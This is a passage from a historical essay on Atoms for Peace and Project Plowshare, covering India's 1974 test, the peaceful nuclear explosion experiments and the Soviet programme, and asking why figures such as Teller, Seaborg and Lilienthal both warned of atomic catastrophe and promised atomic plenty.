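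The documents support much of this reading. One of Strauss's conditions was that any proposal benefit the United States even if the Soviet Union rejected it. Six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. Three days before the speech, he and Winston Churchill discussed the draft in Bermuda. Churchill's secretary, John Colville, recorded that Churchill thought the atomic bomb was something new and terrible, while Eisenhower saw it as just the latest improvement in weapons. By 4 February 1954, officials had drafted a plan to promote the proposal at home and abroad (the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*).

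Some contemporaries noticed the double policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Log Jam Breaking?* (January 1954) reported both the offer to pool material and a firmer American commitment to more atomic weapons of more kinds. The Federation was still encouraged that the Soviet ambassador was talking to the US government at all.

Eisenhower probably wanted Atoms for Peace to be both a propaganda victory and a small first step towards disarmament. Ruth, in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative in the larger context of Eisenhower*, praises it as "masterful Public Diplomacy" and lists "spin" and "psychological operations" among its ingredients. But it failed as arms control, because it did not reduce the American or Soviet stockpile and gave Eisenhower no reason to slow American production. The charge that it provided cover for the build-up therefore describes its effect fairly,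 even if it is too harsh about his motives.

Jacob Hamblin focuses more on the recipient countries. In *The Wretched Atom* (2021) he argues that the United States used promises of atomic plenty to gain influence over poorer countries and access to their uranium and other minerals. It preferred to offer them radioisotopes for farms and hospitals, while governments such as India's wanted the industrial power that rich countries were building for themselves. The exports fit this account fairly well, but the recipients also pursued their own aims. India lobbied hard for help, as Distillations reports, and used it for purposes the United States had not intended.

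### India's bomb and the safeguards

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to moderate it. The reactor, later named CIRUS, started up in 1960. At its full power of 40,000 kilowatts of heat, it could make about 40 grams of plutonium a day, enough for a bomb in about five months. Indian engineers, some of whom had trained in the United States, built a plant to extract the plutonium, using a process the United States had made public.

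India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspectors to check. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken any promise. Homi Sethna, who led India's atomic energy programme at the time, said that the original cooperation agreement was "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built" (Distillations).

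Eisenhower's programme was not the only cause. Canada supplied the reactor as part of its own foreign aid, and Bhabha had started building up Indian atomic research in the 1940s. India might well have made a bomb without American help, though probably later. Distillations also connects the programme with Pakistan, where India's 1974 test made officials more determined to have a bomb. But Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium, and the enrichment technology came largely from designs stolen in the Netherlands, not from its Canadian reactor.

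The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has found more generally that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Assistance gives a country trained people, equipment and sometimes material, which make a bomb cheaper to build. Part of the connection may arise because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor.

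But the American agreements usually included safeguards that gave the United States the right to inspect what it supplied, and the new international agency gradually took over the inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons open all of their nuclear material to the agency's inspectors. Peter Lavoy, a nuclear proliferation expert quoted in Distillations, sees the treaty as a refined version of Atoms for Peace. India never signed it, and after its 1974 test the main nuclear exporters formed a group to tighten their rules.

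President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards are part of the reason, along with American alliances and pressure on countries such as South Korea and Taiwan.

Atoms for Peace should be compared with what would have happened if the United States had kept its reactor technology to itself. The Soviet Union and Britain had already built bombs despite American secrecy, and other reactor suppliers were entering the market. Israel obtained a small American research reactor, which inspectors visited, but it made the plutonium for its bombs in a larger reactor bought from France, which had no international inspection.

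## Project Plowshare: peaceful uses for thermonuclear explosives

Eisenhower had proposed moving fissile material from bombs to reactors. In June 1957 the AEC approved a programme to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions themselves. The programme took the name Project Plowshare from the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Most of the ideas came from the Livermore laboratory in California, which had opened in 1952 to design nuclear weapons. During the Suez crisis of 1956 Harold Brown, a young physicist there, had begun to wonder whether nuclear explosions could dig a new canal.

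Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* traces the idea to Eisenhower's speech, but physicists had discussed it earlier. Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989) reports that a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 considered peacetime uses for the hydrogen bomb. A year later Oppenheimer told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that atomic explosives might help with blasting or with controlling the weather. He did not think this was "a very hopeful avenue of attack", but he did not want to rule it out. He wanted an international agency to monopolize research on atomic explosives, because he thought a national agency could use such research only for war. Plowshare belonged to a national weapons laboratory, and the AEC at first ran it from its Division of Military Application.

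### How an explosion digs a hole or opens a gas field

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand times as much. Fusion fuel is cheap, so a large thermonuclear explosive costs little more than a small one. In 1964 the AEC published the prices it expected to charge industry, $350,000 for 10 kilotons and $600,000 for 2 megatons. At those prices, the energy of a ton of TNT would cost $35 from the smaller explosive and 30 cents from the larger, compared with roughly $100 or more for a ton of chemical explosives.

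Fusion also leaves less radioactive debris than fission. A 100-kiloton explosion that gets 30 per cent of its energy from fission leaves the debris of 30 kilotons of fission, about twice as much as at Hiroshima, while one that gets only 2 per cent from fission leaves the debris of 2 kilotons. Even an explosion with no fission would leave some radioactivity, because neutrons from fusion make the surrounding soil radioactive.

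To dig a crater, engineers lower the explosive down a shaft and plug the shaft above it. The explosion vaporises the nearest rock, forming a cavity of hot gas at enormous pressure. A shock wave reaches the surface and throws the top layer upwards, and then the gas pushes the ground into a dome that bursts. Most of the earth lands outside the hole, and the rest falls back. The charge loses energy to the air if it is too shallow, and nearly all the earth falls back if it is too deep.

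Teller (1963), in *Plowshare*, the published version of a November 1962 lecture to the American Nuclear Society, estimated that a kiloton explosion would dig a crater about 300 feet across. The crater's width grows with the 0.3 power of the energy, so its volume grows with the 0.9 power. A megaton therefore moves about 500 times as much earth as a kiloton, and Teller expected the explosion to cost only twice as much. He put the cost at $10 a cubic yard for a kiloton and 2 cents for a megaton (his scaling law gives nearer 4 cents), compared with about $1 for ordinary digging. Nuclear digging would pay only with explosions of about 50 kilotons or more, over three times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

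Nuclear explosives can also open gas fields where the rock's pores are so poorly connected that gas barely flows into a well. An explosion thousands of feet down cannot lift the ground above it, so it leaves a closed cavity instead of a crater. As the cavity cools, its roof falls in, and the collapse spreads upwards to form a tall "chimney" of broken rock. Gas seeps into the chimney through the surrounding cracks, and engineers drill a new well to collect it.

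A large share of fusion is a disadvantage for this purpose because fusion leaves tritium, which is radioactive and can replace ordinary hydrogen in the gas, where no filter can remove it. The designers therefore wanted explosives that relied almost entirely on fusion for digging and almost entirely on fission for gas.

### Teller's plans and dreams

Edward Teller directed Livermore from 1958 to 1960 and became Plowshare's best-known advocate. In the lecture, he separated the projects he felt sure of from those he called dreams.

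The first group included harbours, which he thought explosions could dig for $1 million to $10 million each. Japan was importing coal from Pennsylvania through the Panama Canal, and a harbour at Katalla, Alaska, might let it buy Alaskan coal instead. Japan, the first country to suffer from an atomic bomb, might then be the first to benefit from a peaceful nuclear explosion. He also proposed a $20 million canal through the Aleutian chain and an almost $1 billion canal across the Malay Peninsula. Explosions could strip away a thousand feet of rock to expose minerals, and more plentiful raw materials might remove one cause of war.

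His dreams included distilling seawater in hot, shattered rock miles underground and smelting iron while the ore was still in the ground. He thought an explosion on the moon might boil water out of the rocks there, and suggested calling this plan "Project Moses".

Teller was candid about many of the difficulties. He said harbours are needed only where people live, and people would not tolerate explosions nearby. He thought the seawater scheme would probably fail. He admitted that nobody had yet made an explosive clean enough for workers to enter the crater immediately, though he expected one within a few years. His plans depended on developing such an explosive, yet he dismissed public fear of fallout as exaggerated.

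### Twenty-seven tests

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. Three of them used several explosives at once, for a total of 35 explosions. Fifteen of the tests were mainly for developing explosives, six were for digging, three were for increasing natural gas production, two were for studying how to bury the charges, and one had several purposes.

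| Test | Date | Energy in kilotons | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnome | 10 December 1961 | 3 | Recover heat and radioisotopes from a salt bed | Radioactive steam escaped, and the heat was unusable |
| Sedan | 6 July 1962 | 104 | Dig a large crater | Crater 1,280 feet wide and 320 feet deep |
| Palanquin | 14 April 1965 | 4.3 | Study fallout from digging in hard rock | More radiation than expected |
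| Gasbuggy | 10 December 1967 | 29 | Release natural gas | Gas contained tritium |
| Buggy | 12 March 1968 | Five of 1.08 | Dig a ditch with a row of charges | Ditch 855 feet long and 65 feet deep |
| Rulison | 10 September 1969 | 40 | Release natural gas | High output, but gas contained tritium |
| Rio Blanco | 17 May 1973 | Three of 33 | Release gas from several depths | The three chimneys did not join |

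Several hundred people, including reporters and guests from 13 countries, came to New Mexico to watch the Gnome test. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) describes how a cloud of radioactive steam came out of the shaft minutes after the explosion. Officials had to close the exit road and wash down cars. Teller replied that the organisers had chosen the place and weather with such a leak in mind, and that it did no damage. He conceded that the steam carried too much corrosive salt for its heat to be of practical use. The test was more useful to geologists, who learned from its shock waves that the rock deep under the Mississippi basin differs from the rock further west.

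Sedan moved about 7.5 million cubic yards of earth. At the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) 1964 prices, the explosive would have cost 5 to 8 cents a cubic yard, so the central claim about cost was correct for the explosive alone. About 30 per cent of the energy came from fission, and a radioactive cloud rose to 12,000 feet and drifted east. Workers first entered the crater seven months later. The AEC's *Annual Report to Congress for 1963* said this work had "conclusively proved" that thermonuclear explosives could move earth safely on a large scale. One crater in the loose soil of a desert test site could not prove that, because nobody had shown what would happen near a town or whether the sides of a crater would stand in wet clay.

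### A harbour near Point Hope

Project Chariot would have blasted a harbour at Cape Thompson, on the north-western coast of Alaska. *Project Plowshare*, from the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that the 1958 plan included an entrance channel 6,000 feet long and 1,200 feet wide. The five explosives would have released 2.4 megatons. By November 1960 Livermore had cut the total to 280 kilotons, using one charge of 200 kilotons and four of 20, which also saved several million dollars. The harbour had no obvious customers, and sea ice closes that coast for most of the year. Livermore increasingly described the project as an experiment.

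In June 1959 Teller told Alaskans, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card." The AEC described the site as far from any human habitation, but the Inupiat village of Point Hope was about thirty miles away, and its people hunted caribou in the area. The villagers formed a village council and wrote letters of protest. At a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk, a resident, told AEC officials she was sure they would not like to see their own homeland blasted by people who did not live there.

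Biologists at the University of Alaska objected that the AEC had planned no study of the effects on plants and animals. The AEC then paid for 42 studies, which filled 1,200 pages. The studies confirmed that radioactivity could pass from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to the villagers who ate the caribou. A small amount of fallout over a wide area might therefore matter more to Point Hope than to a town that bought its food from elsewhere. Two of the biologists, Leslie Viereck and William Pruitt, lost their university posts after disputing the AEC's public account of the work. The university gave both men honorary degrees in 1993.

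The AEC postponed Chariot in 1962. Pell writes that the agency never formally cancelled the plan, while the U.S. Department of Energy counts it as cancelled. No nuclear explosion took place at the site, but in 1962 government scientists buried contaminated soil from Nevada nearby to study how water would spread the contamination, and the people of Point Hope did not find out until thirty years later.

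### Gas that nobody could sell

By the late 1960s Plowshare's main industrial partners were gas companies. Before the Gasbuggy test, the El Paso Natural Gas Company and the government predicted that the explosion would make two-thirds of the gas around the well recoverable, seven times as much as ordinary methods would. The chimney formed as planned, 335 feet high and 160 feet wide, and the rock contained the explosion. But El Paso never sold any of the gas because it contained tritium.

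Rulison used a fission explosive to reduce this problem, but some tritium remained and the AEC would not allow the gas to be sold. The project was expected to cost $6.5 million, with industry paying 90 per cent, but the Austral Oil Company spent nearly twice what it had planned. In one month the well produced almost 6 million cubic metres of gas, worth about $36,000 at the average American wellhead price in 1970 of about 17 cents per thousand cubic feet. Even if the gas had been clean and output had never fallen, the well would have needed about 15 years to earn back the original estimate.

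Rio Blanco cost $8.9 million, of which industry paid 85 per cent. Its three explosions, one above another, were supposed to make a single tall chimney but made three separate ones, and the top one contained no gas. By 1974 the government and its partners had spent about $82 million on nuclear gas production. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, 25 years of sales would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of that sum.

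The advocates had a good answer to the fear of radiation. In March 1970 a federal judge ruled that burning off gas at Rulison did not threaten public health. The AEC expected Rio Blanco to expose local people to less than one per cent of the radiation they received from natural sources in a year. But customers could buy gas without added tritium, and companies were developing ways to crack rock with high-pressure water. Adding much to the gas supply would also have required hundreds of explosions. Livermore's own *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concluded that every peaceful application still needed more research to prove its worth.

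### The canal studies

The largest project that Plowshare's planners studied seriously was a new sea-level canal, without locks, between the Atlantic and the Pacific. An engineering paper, *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964), estimated that nuclear explosives could cut the cost of digging by as much as 90 per cent and the total cost by about 65 per cent. That year Congress set up a commission to investigate, with a budget of $17.5 million.

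Ernest Graves, the army officer who led the engineers working with Livermore on excavation, explained in a 1980s interview why the savings disappeared. Much of the favoured route in Panama ran through clay shale, which slides unless the banks are very shallow, as the builders of the existing canal had learned from enormous landslides. A bank that has failed needs an even gentler slope. In Graves's example, shale that might have stood at one in six will afterwards stand only at one in twenty. Engineers could not shape an explosion's crater to suit the ground. If the sides slid in, machines would have to remove the rubble, and there would be no reason to use explosives.

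The explosions would also have affected a huge area. Graves recalled that about 30,000 people would have had to leave their homes, and nobody found a solution for them. Later research showed that the shaking in Panama City would be ten times as strong as planners had first thought. On a route through Nicaragua and Costa Rica, the authorities would have had to move more than a quarter of a million people during the explosions and for about a year afterwards. Dealing with these dangers made up about half of that route's estimated cost of $3.5 billion.

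In December 1970 the commission advised the government not to base any decision about the canal on nuclear digging. Pell reports this as a finding that the method was not feasible, but the commission recommended developing it further and was confident that nuclear explosions would someday move earth on a massive scale. Graves thought politics had mattered more than engineering, because Panama wanted control of its existing canal and feared an economic collapse once construction of the new one ended.

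### Why Plowshare needed weapons tests

Unlike a reactor programme, Plowshare needed bomb designers, because its product was a nuclear explosive. Peaceful explosives resembled weapons so closely that the AEC at first classified the whole programme as secret. In November 1963 Gerald Johnson of Livermore wrote in Physics Today that Plowshare would employ "the same technology and people" that had developed the weapons. The 15 tests for developing explosives used skills that weapons designers also needed. In the reactor version of the promise, ending the arms race would free people and material for peaceful work, but ending weapons development would have made Plowshare's work much harder.

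Critics suspected that the programme existed to protect testing, and Graves agreed, saying there was "no question" that Livermore's civilian scientists had conceived it "as a means to assure testing". In the same interview, published as *Engineer Memoirs*, he said they came up with the idea of peaceful explosions while a pause in testing had left them with little to do. The dates do not fit this second claim, because Livermore held its first conference on the subject in February 1957 and the pause did not begin until October 1958.

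But a test ban was already under discussion. On 24 June 1957 Teller and Ernest Lawrence told Eisenhower at the White House that a few more years of testing would produce bombs almost free of fallout. The AEC approved Plowshare three days later. Lewis Strauss, its chairman, reportedly hoped that peaceful explosions would improve world opinion of weapons tests. Protecting testing was probably a motive from the beginning, but it cannot have been the only one, since gas companies with no interest in weapons spent millions of their own dollars on the idea.

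Peaceful explosions were a serious problem for test ban negotiators because a country that carried them out could learn things about weapons that other treaty members had given up the chance to learn. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by allowing underground explosions, except those that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Teller opposed the treaty before the Senate. Glenn Seaborg, by then the AEC's chairman, supported both the treaty and Plowshare.

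The AEC argued that debris would break the treaty only if it exceeded accepted safety standards. Livermore's scientists also said they could make explosives so clean that nobody would detect any debris across a border. Graves, who worked on the programme at the time, called this claim "really stretching credibility". He thought the canal would have required a change to the treaty. The Palanquin test released less than a third of the Hiroshima bomb's energy, but it sent debris about 8,000 feet into the air, and the cloud almost reached Canada. The treaty did not stop small experiments, and five of the six digging tests came after it. Pell counts six Plowshare tests before the treaty, but the official list has only four.

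The AEC ended Plowshare on 30 June 1975, according to the official chronology, though some accounts give 1977. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited individual peaceful nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. The 1996 test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, bans them altogether.

### The Soviet programme

In November 1949 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky claimed that his country was already using atomic energy to level mountains and irrigate deserts, though it had carried out only one nuclear test. In 1963 Teller suspected that large Soviet and Chinese blasts in the 1950s had been nuclear, and complained that the Russians would not let Americans inspect the sites. He was wrong about the blasts, since the Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions began in 1965 and China had no bomb until 1964.

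The Soviet programme eventually became much larger than the American one. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 devices for 13 purposes. Official Russian volumes give totals of 115 and 124, so the exact number is uncertain. More than half of the explosions were used to make storage cavities in salt or to send shock waves deep into the earth to map its layers. Another 17 per cent were for oil and gas production, according to the revised edition of *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*.

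Some of these explosions were useful. In 1966 a 30-kiloton explosion sealed a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning out of control for almost three years. In 1971 Soviet engineers dug part of a planned canal with three explosives that got about 98 per cent of their energy from fusion, so Teller had been right that much cleaner explosives were possible. But the first large digging test, in January 1965, sent debris as far as Japan, and other explosions contaminated land and water in the Soviet Union. Graves thought the Soviet programme had perhaps been more successful than Plowshare, partly because the country had so much land and its government faced less public opposition. The programme never reshaped the land as Vyshinsky had described, and the canal remained unfinished.

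### What Teller said in 1945

Teller had once warned strongly of catastrophe himself. On 2 July 1945 he wrote to Szilard that what they were working on was so terrible that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He hoped that if the public learned the facts, everyone would see that another war would be fatal. He thought using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince them.

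That autumn, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton advised the government against developing a hydrogen bomb. Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won through such a disaster. Teller disagreed. In a letter to Fermi on 31 October, quoted by Galison and Bernstein, he called moral opposition to the weapon "a fallacy". He argued that if the bomb was possible, American restraint could only delay it by some years. He also argued that governments could avoid its "terrible consequences" through careful planning, and that international control would be more stable if they knew how great the danger was.

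In 1945, Teller used the danger as an argument for both the weapon and international control. By 1962 he still argued for the weapon but had largely abandoned the warning. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, written with Allen Brown, he argued that a country with good shelters could survive a nuclear attack and recover. He also wrote, "We will change the earth's surface to suit us." In his Plowshare lecture that November, he said people had "once considered" thermonuclear explosives an instrument of ultimate terror. Yet the weapons had become far more numerous and powerful since 1945. His growing distrust of the Soviet Union explains why he wanted a stronger arsenal, but it does not show that war had become less dangerous.

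Teller therefore belongs among the scientists who warned, at least in the 1940s, but most of Plowshare's staff do not. Many had made their careers designing weapons and were too young to have joined the debates of 1945, when Harold Brown was 17. Unlike Teller, Theodore Taylor promoted nuclear explosives before he warned about them. He designed bombs at Los Alamos and proposed exploding them under ice to produce radioisotopes, then spent much of the 1970s warning that terrorists could steal plutonium and build a bomb.

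## Why people held both messages

In a private letter of July 1945, Edward Teller wrote that his work on the bomb was so terrible that no protest could redeem it. By 1962 he was proposing to dig harbours with nuclear explosions. These statements were made seventeen years apart, so Teller may never have held both views at once. The dates of other people's statements matter for the same reason.

The table gives a well-known warning and promise from each of ten people, with rough ratings of their strength. A "grave" warning is one about the ruin of whole countries or of civilisation. An "extravagant" promise is one of nearly free energy or a transformed world.

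| Person | Warning | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer | Grave, 1945: no benefit could make up for the devastation of the earth | Moderate, 1947: a substantial world supply in thirty to fifty years |
| Leo Szilard | Grave, 1947: the weapons would get worse, and most of his colleagues thought only a miracle could prevent war | Moderate, 1947: competitive where coal was expensive |
| Lee DuBridge | Grave, 1947: giving up every peaceful use would be a bargain if it prevented atomic war | Modest, 1947: a major source in thirty to fifty years, never very cheap |
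| James Conant | Grave, 1949: the hydrogen bomb's dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage | Very modest, 1951: a disappointment by 2000 |
| Harold Urey | Grave, 1946: every scientist he knew was frightened | Very little |
| Robert Hutchins | Grave, 1945: only fear of the bomb might save the world from it | Extravagant, 1945: heat, light and power at almost no cost |
| David Lilienthal | Serious, 1946: inspection alone would not prevent an atomic arms race | Strong, 1946: one of the greatest discoveries ever made |
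| Glenn Seaborg | Grave, 1945: the Franck Report | Extravagant, 1970: cheap energy for thousands of years |
| Edward Teller | Grave, 1945: another war would be fatal | Extravagant, 1962: explosions would reshape the earth |
| Lewis Strauss | Slight, 1954: a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city | Extravagant, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter |

Eight of the ten scientists issued grave warnings. Five of these eight (Oppenheimer, Szilard, DuBridge, Conant and Urey) promised little or expected the benefits to come slowly. Urey, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium-235, wrote in *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 that he wanted to frighten his readers. Seaborg and Teller made extravagant promises, but many years after their warnings.

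Only Hutchins combined a grave warning with an extravagant promise in the same period. Six days after Hiroshima, he said on the radio that the bomb might be "the good news of damnation", because it might frighten nations into forming a world society. Strauss was nearly the opposite. He told reporters in March 1954 that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, but he was describing American strength and did not want to limit it.

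In the 1940s, the people who warned most gravely usually promised least. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because ten famous people are not a fair sample, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge and Conant sat on the same committee and read the same reports. The five modest forecasters were also scientists who knew how hard the engineering would be, whereas Hutchins had trained as a lawyer. General Groves expected competitive atomic power to take decades but gave no comparable warning, which suggests that knowledge of the engineering restrained promises more than fear of war did. Oppenheimer also held back because he thought talk of benefits might distract people from the danger.

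### When both messages depended on politics

A person can believe, without contradiction, that atomic energy will ruin the world if nations fight and enrich it if they keep the peace. Szilard, DuBridge and Oppenheimer reasoned roughly like this between 1945 and 1947. But this explanation does not fit anyone who promised plenty without mentioning peace or control, or who wanted large reactors even after concluding that nations would not agree.

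Strauss attached no such condition to cheap electricity. He expected an age of peace but did not say what governments would have to do to get it. Seaborg put the benefits first. In his introduction to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1970), a booklet of his speeches, he wrote that learning to use nuclear energy wisely would help build a world in which its military uses no longer threatened anyone.

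The journalist William Laurence still believed that atomic plenty depended on peace, but he came to think that the bomb itself would keep the peace, without an international agreement. According to Undark (2017), he wavered for years between the danger and the promise, which he saw as two paths that people had to choose between. Then he watched the mushroom cloud of a hydrogen bomb and decided that it was a "protective umbrella", because any country that started a war would now face certain destruction.

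Laurence's change of mind makes the explanation harder to test, since almost anyone can make the two messages consistent by choosing a suitable condition afterwards. Consistency also doesn't explain why anyone made promises, since DuBridge and Urey held consistent views and promised very little.

### Guilt, redemption and comfort

On 28 October 1946, the day Truman named him chairman of the AEC, Lilienthal said in *On the Future of Atomic Energy* (1946) that it was natural to think of atomic energy as a terrible force, but he called it "one of the most magnificent discoveries of all time". He left the AEC in 1950 and kept silent about the atom for thirteen years. He then published *Change, Hope and the Bomb*, in which he argued that people had been mainly wrong about the atom's place in the modern world, according to the summary in Princeton University Press's 2015 reissue.

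In the book, Lilienthal admitted that he had shared, and encouraged in others, a belief that whatever had produced so terrible a weapon must also have a great peaceful use. The Kirkus reviewer of the original *Change, Hope and the Bomb* thought his chapter on the peaceful atom was perhaps the most disturbing part, because it described how impractical the hopes were and how people had failed to recognise the dangers. In *Our Nuclear Future*, the historian Weart wrote that nothing he had read about nuclear affairs impressed him more than Lilienthal's ideas from the 1960s and later.

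Seaborg described a similar feeling among his colleagues. In a 1993 memoir, excerpted in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Glenn Seaborg’s autobiography* (2022), he recalled the hope that breeder reactors would end the competition between a growing population and limited resources. He wrote that many people who had worked on the wartime bomb found the prospect of such "redeeming social values" exhilarating.

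The historian Paul Boyer was more interested in the public. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), he treats visions of an atomic utopia as an "anodyne to terror" that soothed people who had just learned that a single bomb could destroy their city. This can explain why newspapers printed predictions of atomic cars and artificial suns so soon after Hiroshima, even if the people making them felt no guilt. It also fits Eisenhower's efforts in 1953 to find a speech that did not end with mutual destruction. But Kirkus Reviews (1985) notes that Boyer found almost every conceivable view of the bomb among Americans of the late 1940s. Finding both terror and hope in a country does not show that the same people felt both, or that one caused the other.

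Promises of atomic plenty began before the bomb existed, which counts against explaining them by guilt over the bomb or a need for comfort in the face of it. In July 1940, *Collier's* published an article by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, who expected atomic power to bring "unparalleled richness and opportunity for all". He thought abundance would remove class distinctions and make war obsolete. *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War* (Farrell, 1995) connects the article with the 1939 New York World's Fair and its "World of Tomorrow". One American worker in ten was still unemployed in 1940, so readers had reasons to want abundance other than fear of the bomb.

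Scientists on the bomb project were planning peaceful uses of atomic energy before Hiroshima. *Nucleonics* (Eilbert 2025), a thesis on the Chicago laboratory, shows that the 1944 prospectus described a new field of research and industry that would include power reactors and nuclear medicine. Its writers also expected weapons, so some may already have felt uneasy, but they had a strong professional interest in the new field whether they felt guilty or not.

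Guilt does not seem to explain the promises of atomic plenty, because scientists who felt it strongly did not promise the most. Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", but that year he gave the United Nations only a cautious forecast of atomic power. In June 1945, Franck and his colleagues were willing to ration uranium so strictly that no large atomic power stations could have been built.

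Eilbert also gives a reason to be careful with explanations based on conscience. Much of the evidence about the Chicago scientists comes from personal papers that they or their families gave to the university, often in no clear order. The papers mix private opinions with official work, which encourages historians to look for moral struggles and pay less attention to the laboratory's aims as an organisation.

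In 1947 Lilienthal opposed publishing a gloomy forecast, partly because the promise of atomic power was helping to keep the programme out of military hands. In 1963 he recalled having been convinced that the atom must have a good use. Both motives may have been real, but only the political one appears in records made at the time.

Guilt therefore cannot explain where the promise of plenty came from, though it may explain why some people kept believing it after their own experts warned them about the cost. Lilienthal also gave up on atomic power just before the rush of reactor orders in the 1960s.

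### Budgets, laboratories and the standing of science

The Atomic Energy Commission made weapons and promoted peaceful uses, and it had to ask Congress for money for both. If these incentives explain what its officials said, we would expect that they rarely published forecasts that hurt their own programmes, and that outsiders with nothing to gain promised less than they did.

Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, gave an example of how the agency promoted itself. President Kennedy ordered a new study of civilian nuclear power in March 1962. Seaborg (1988) admits in *Introduction to the Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* that he and his assistant had planted the idea in the White House, hoping to interest Kennedy and give civilian power a higher priority.

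But the study they wanted forecast 40 million kilowatts by 1980, which proved too low. The AEC's forecasts became much too high only after electricity companies started buying reactors. After the Oyster Creek order, it expected between 60 and 90 million kilowatts by 1980. Companies then ordered 67 reactors between 1966 and 1968, and the AEC's forecast rose to between 130 and 170 million. AEC officials had a reason to believe good news, but the electricity companies believed it too, and they were spending their own money.

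Institutional interests were clearer in arguments over which reactor to build. In November 1969 the federal Budget Bureau told the AEC that it could keep only one of two experimental breeders. Three commissioners voted for the molten-salt reactor that Oak Ridge was developing, while Seaborg and one other chose a design based on ordinary water-cooled reactors. The result made the commissioners uneasy because Clarence Larson, one of the three, had worked at Oak Ridge. Seaborg went back to the bureau and got some money for both.

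Most of the money went to a third design, a breeder cooled by liquid sodium. Seaborg conceded in his 1993 memoir that the AEC may have put too many of its "breeder eggs" in that basket, and that the country had needed breeders less urgently than the agency had claimed. He said the commissioners did not fully realise this until they had committed most of the programme's resources.

By the mid-1960s the AEC also had more weapons plants than it needed. In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the AEC would cut its production of enriched uranium by 25 per cent and close four plutonium reactors. Three of these were at Hanford, where about 2,000 of the 8,300 jobs were at risk. According to Seaborg, the AEC also wanted to keep the uranium mines in business until civilian reactors created enough demand. Nuclear power could use the output of mines and enrichment plants that the country had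 built for bombs.

All this explains the AEC's promises better than it explains anyone's warnings. An agency that makes bombs has a reason to emphasise foreign threats, but little reason to tell people that an atomic war would destroy their civilisation. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, complained to Lilienthal that the AEC's leaders avoided doing anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress" or to the armed forces, as Hewlett and Duncan record. Einstein's Emergency Committee, by contrast, raised money by warning people. Scientists generally had to think about their public standing, so a colleague urged Oppenheimer in 1945 to play down the terrors.

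There is also substantial evidence against the explanation. Lilienthal disliked his advisers' discouraging forecast of atomic power, but the AEC still published it in 1948. In 1940, before there was an AEC or a budget to defend, Langer promised more than almost any official did later.

### Seaborg before and after 1961

If holding office changes what people say, their statements should change when they take a post and change back when they leave, without new facts to explain the difference. Seaborg seems an obvious example. He signed the Franck Report in 1945, but in 1970, as chairman of the AEC, he was promising almost unlimited energy.

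In testimony to Congress in October 1969, reprinted in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission booklet, he argued for nuclear power by comparing how much fuel coal and nuclear plants would need. He expected the United States to have 1.5 billion kilowatts of generating capacity by 2000. If all of it were coal-fired and ran at three-quarters of capacity, it would burn about ten million tons of coal a day, enough to fill 100,000 railway wagons. Nuclear plants would consume three tons of fissile material a day. The comparison is about right, although American capacity in 2000 was a little over half what he expected.

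Seaborg acknowledged the risks of nuclear power but called its environmental problems "manageable", and said its benefits would outweigh its risks by a wider margin than with most modern technologies. He also complained that the military atom had always drawn public attention away from the peaceful one. In 1945, Oppenheimer had worried that the peaceful atom would draw attention away from the military one.

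But Seaborg had begun to change long before he became chairman. In 1947, as a part-time adviser, he was already arguing that the AEC should build a power reactor to find out what was wrong with it. In 1949 he could not bring himself to oppose the hydrogen bomb. He still held some of his earlier concerns. The Science History Institute's *Dr. Seaborg Goes to Washington* describes how, while serving as a science adviser from 1959, he urged President Eisenhower to pursue arms control and a ban on atmospheric tests.

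Seaborg continued to support arms control as chairman. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits him with leading the negotiations for the 1963 test ban, but by his own account the diplomat Averell Harriman led them, and Seaborg went to Moscow for the signing. His main contribution came afterwards, when he spent a full day answering senators' questions. He predicted that the treaty would still allow experiments with peaceful nuclear explosions, which helped persuade several doubtful senators to vote for it.

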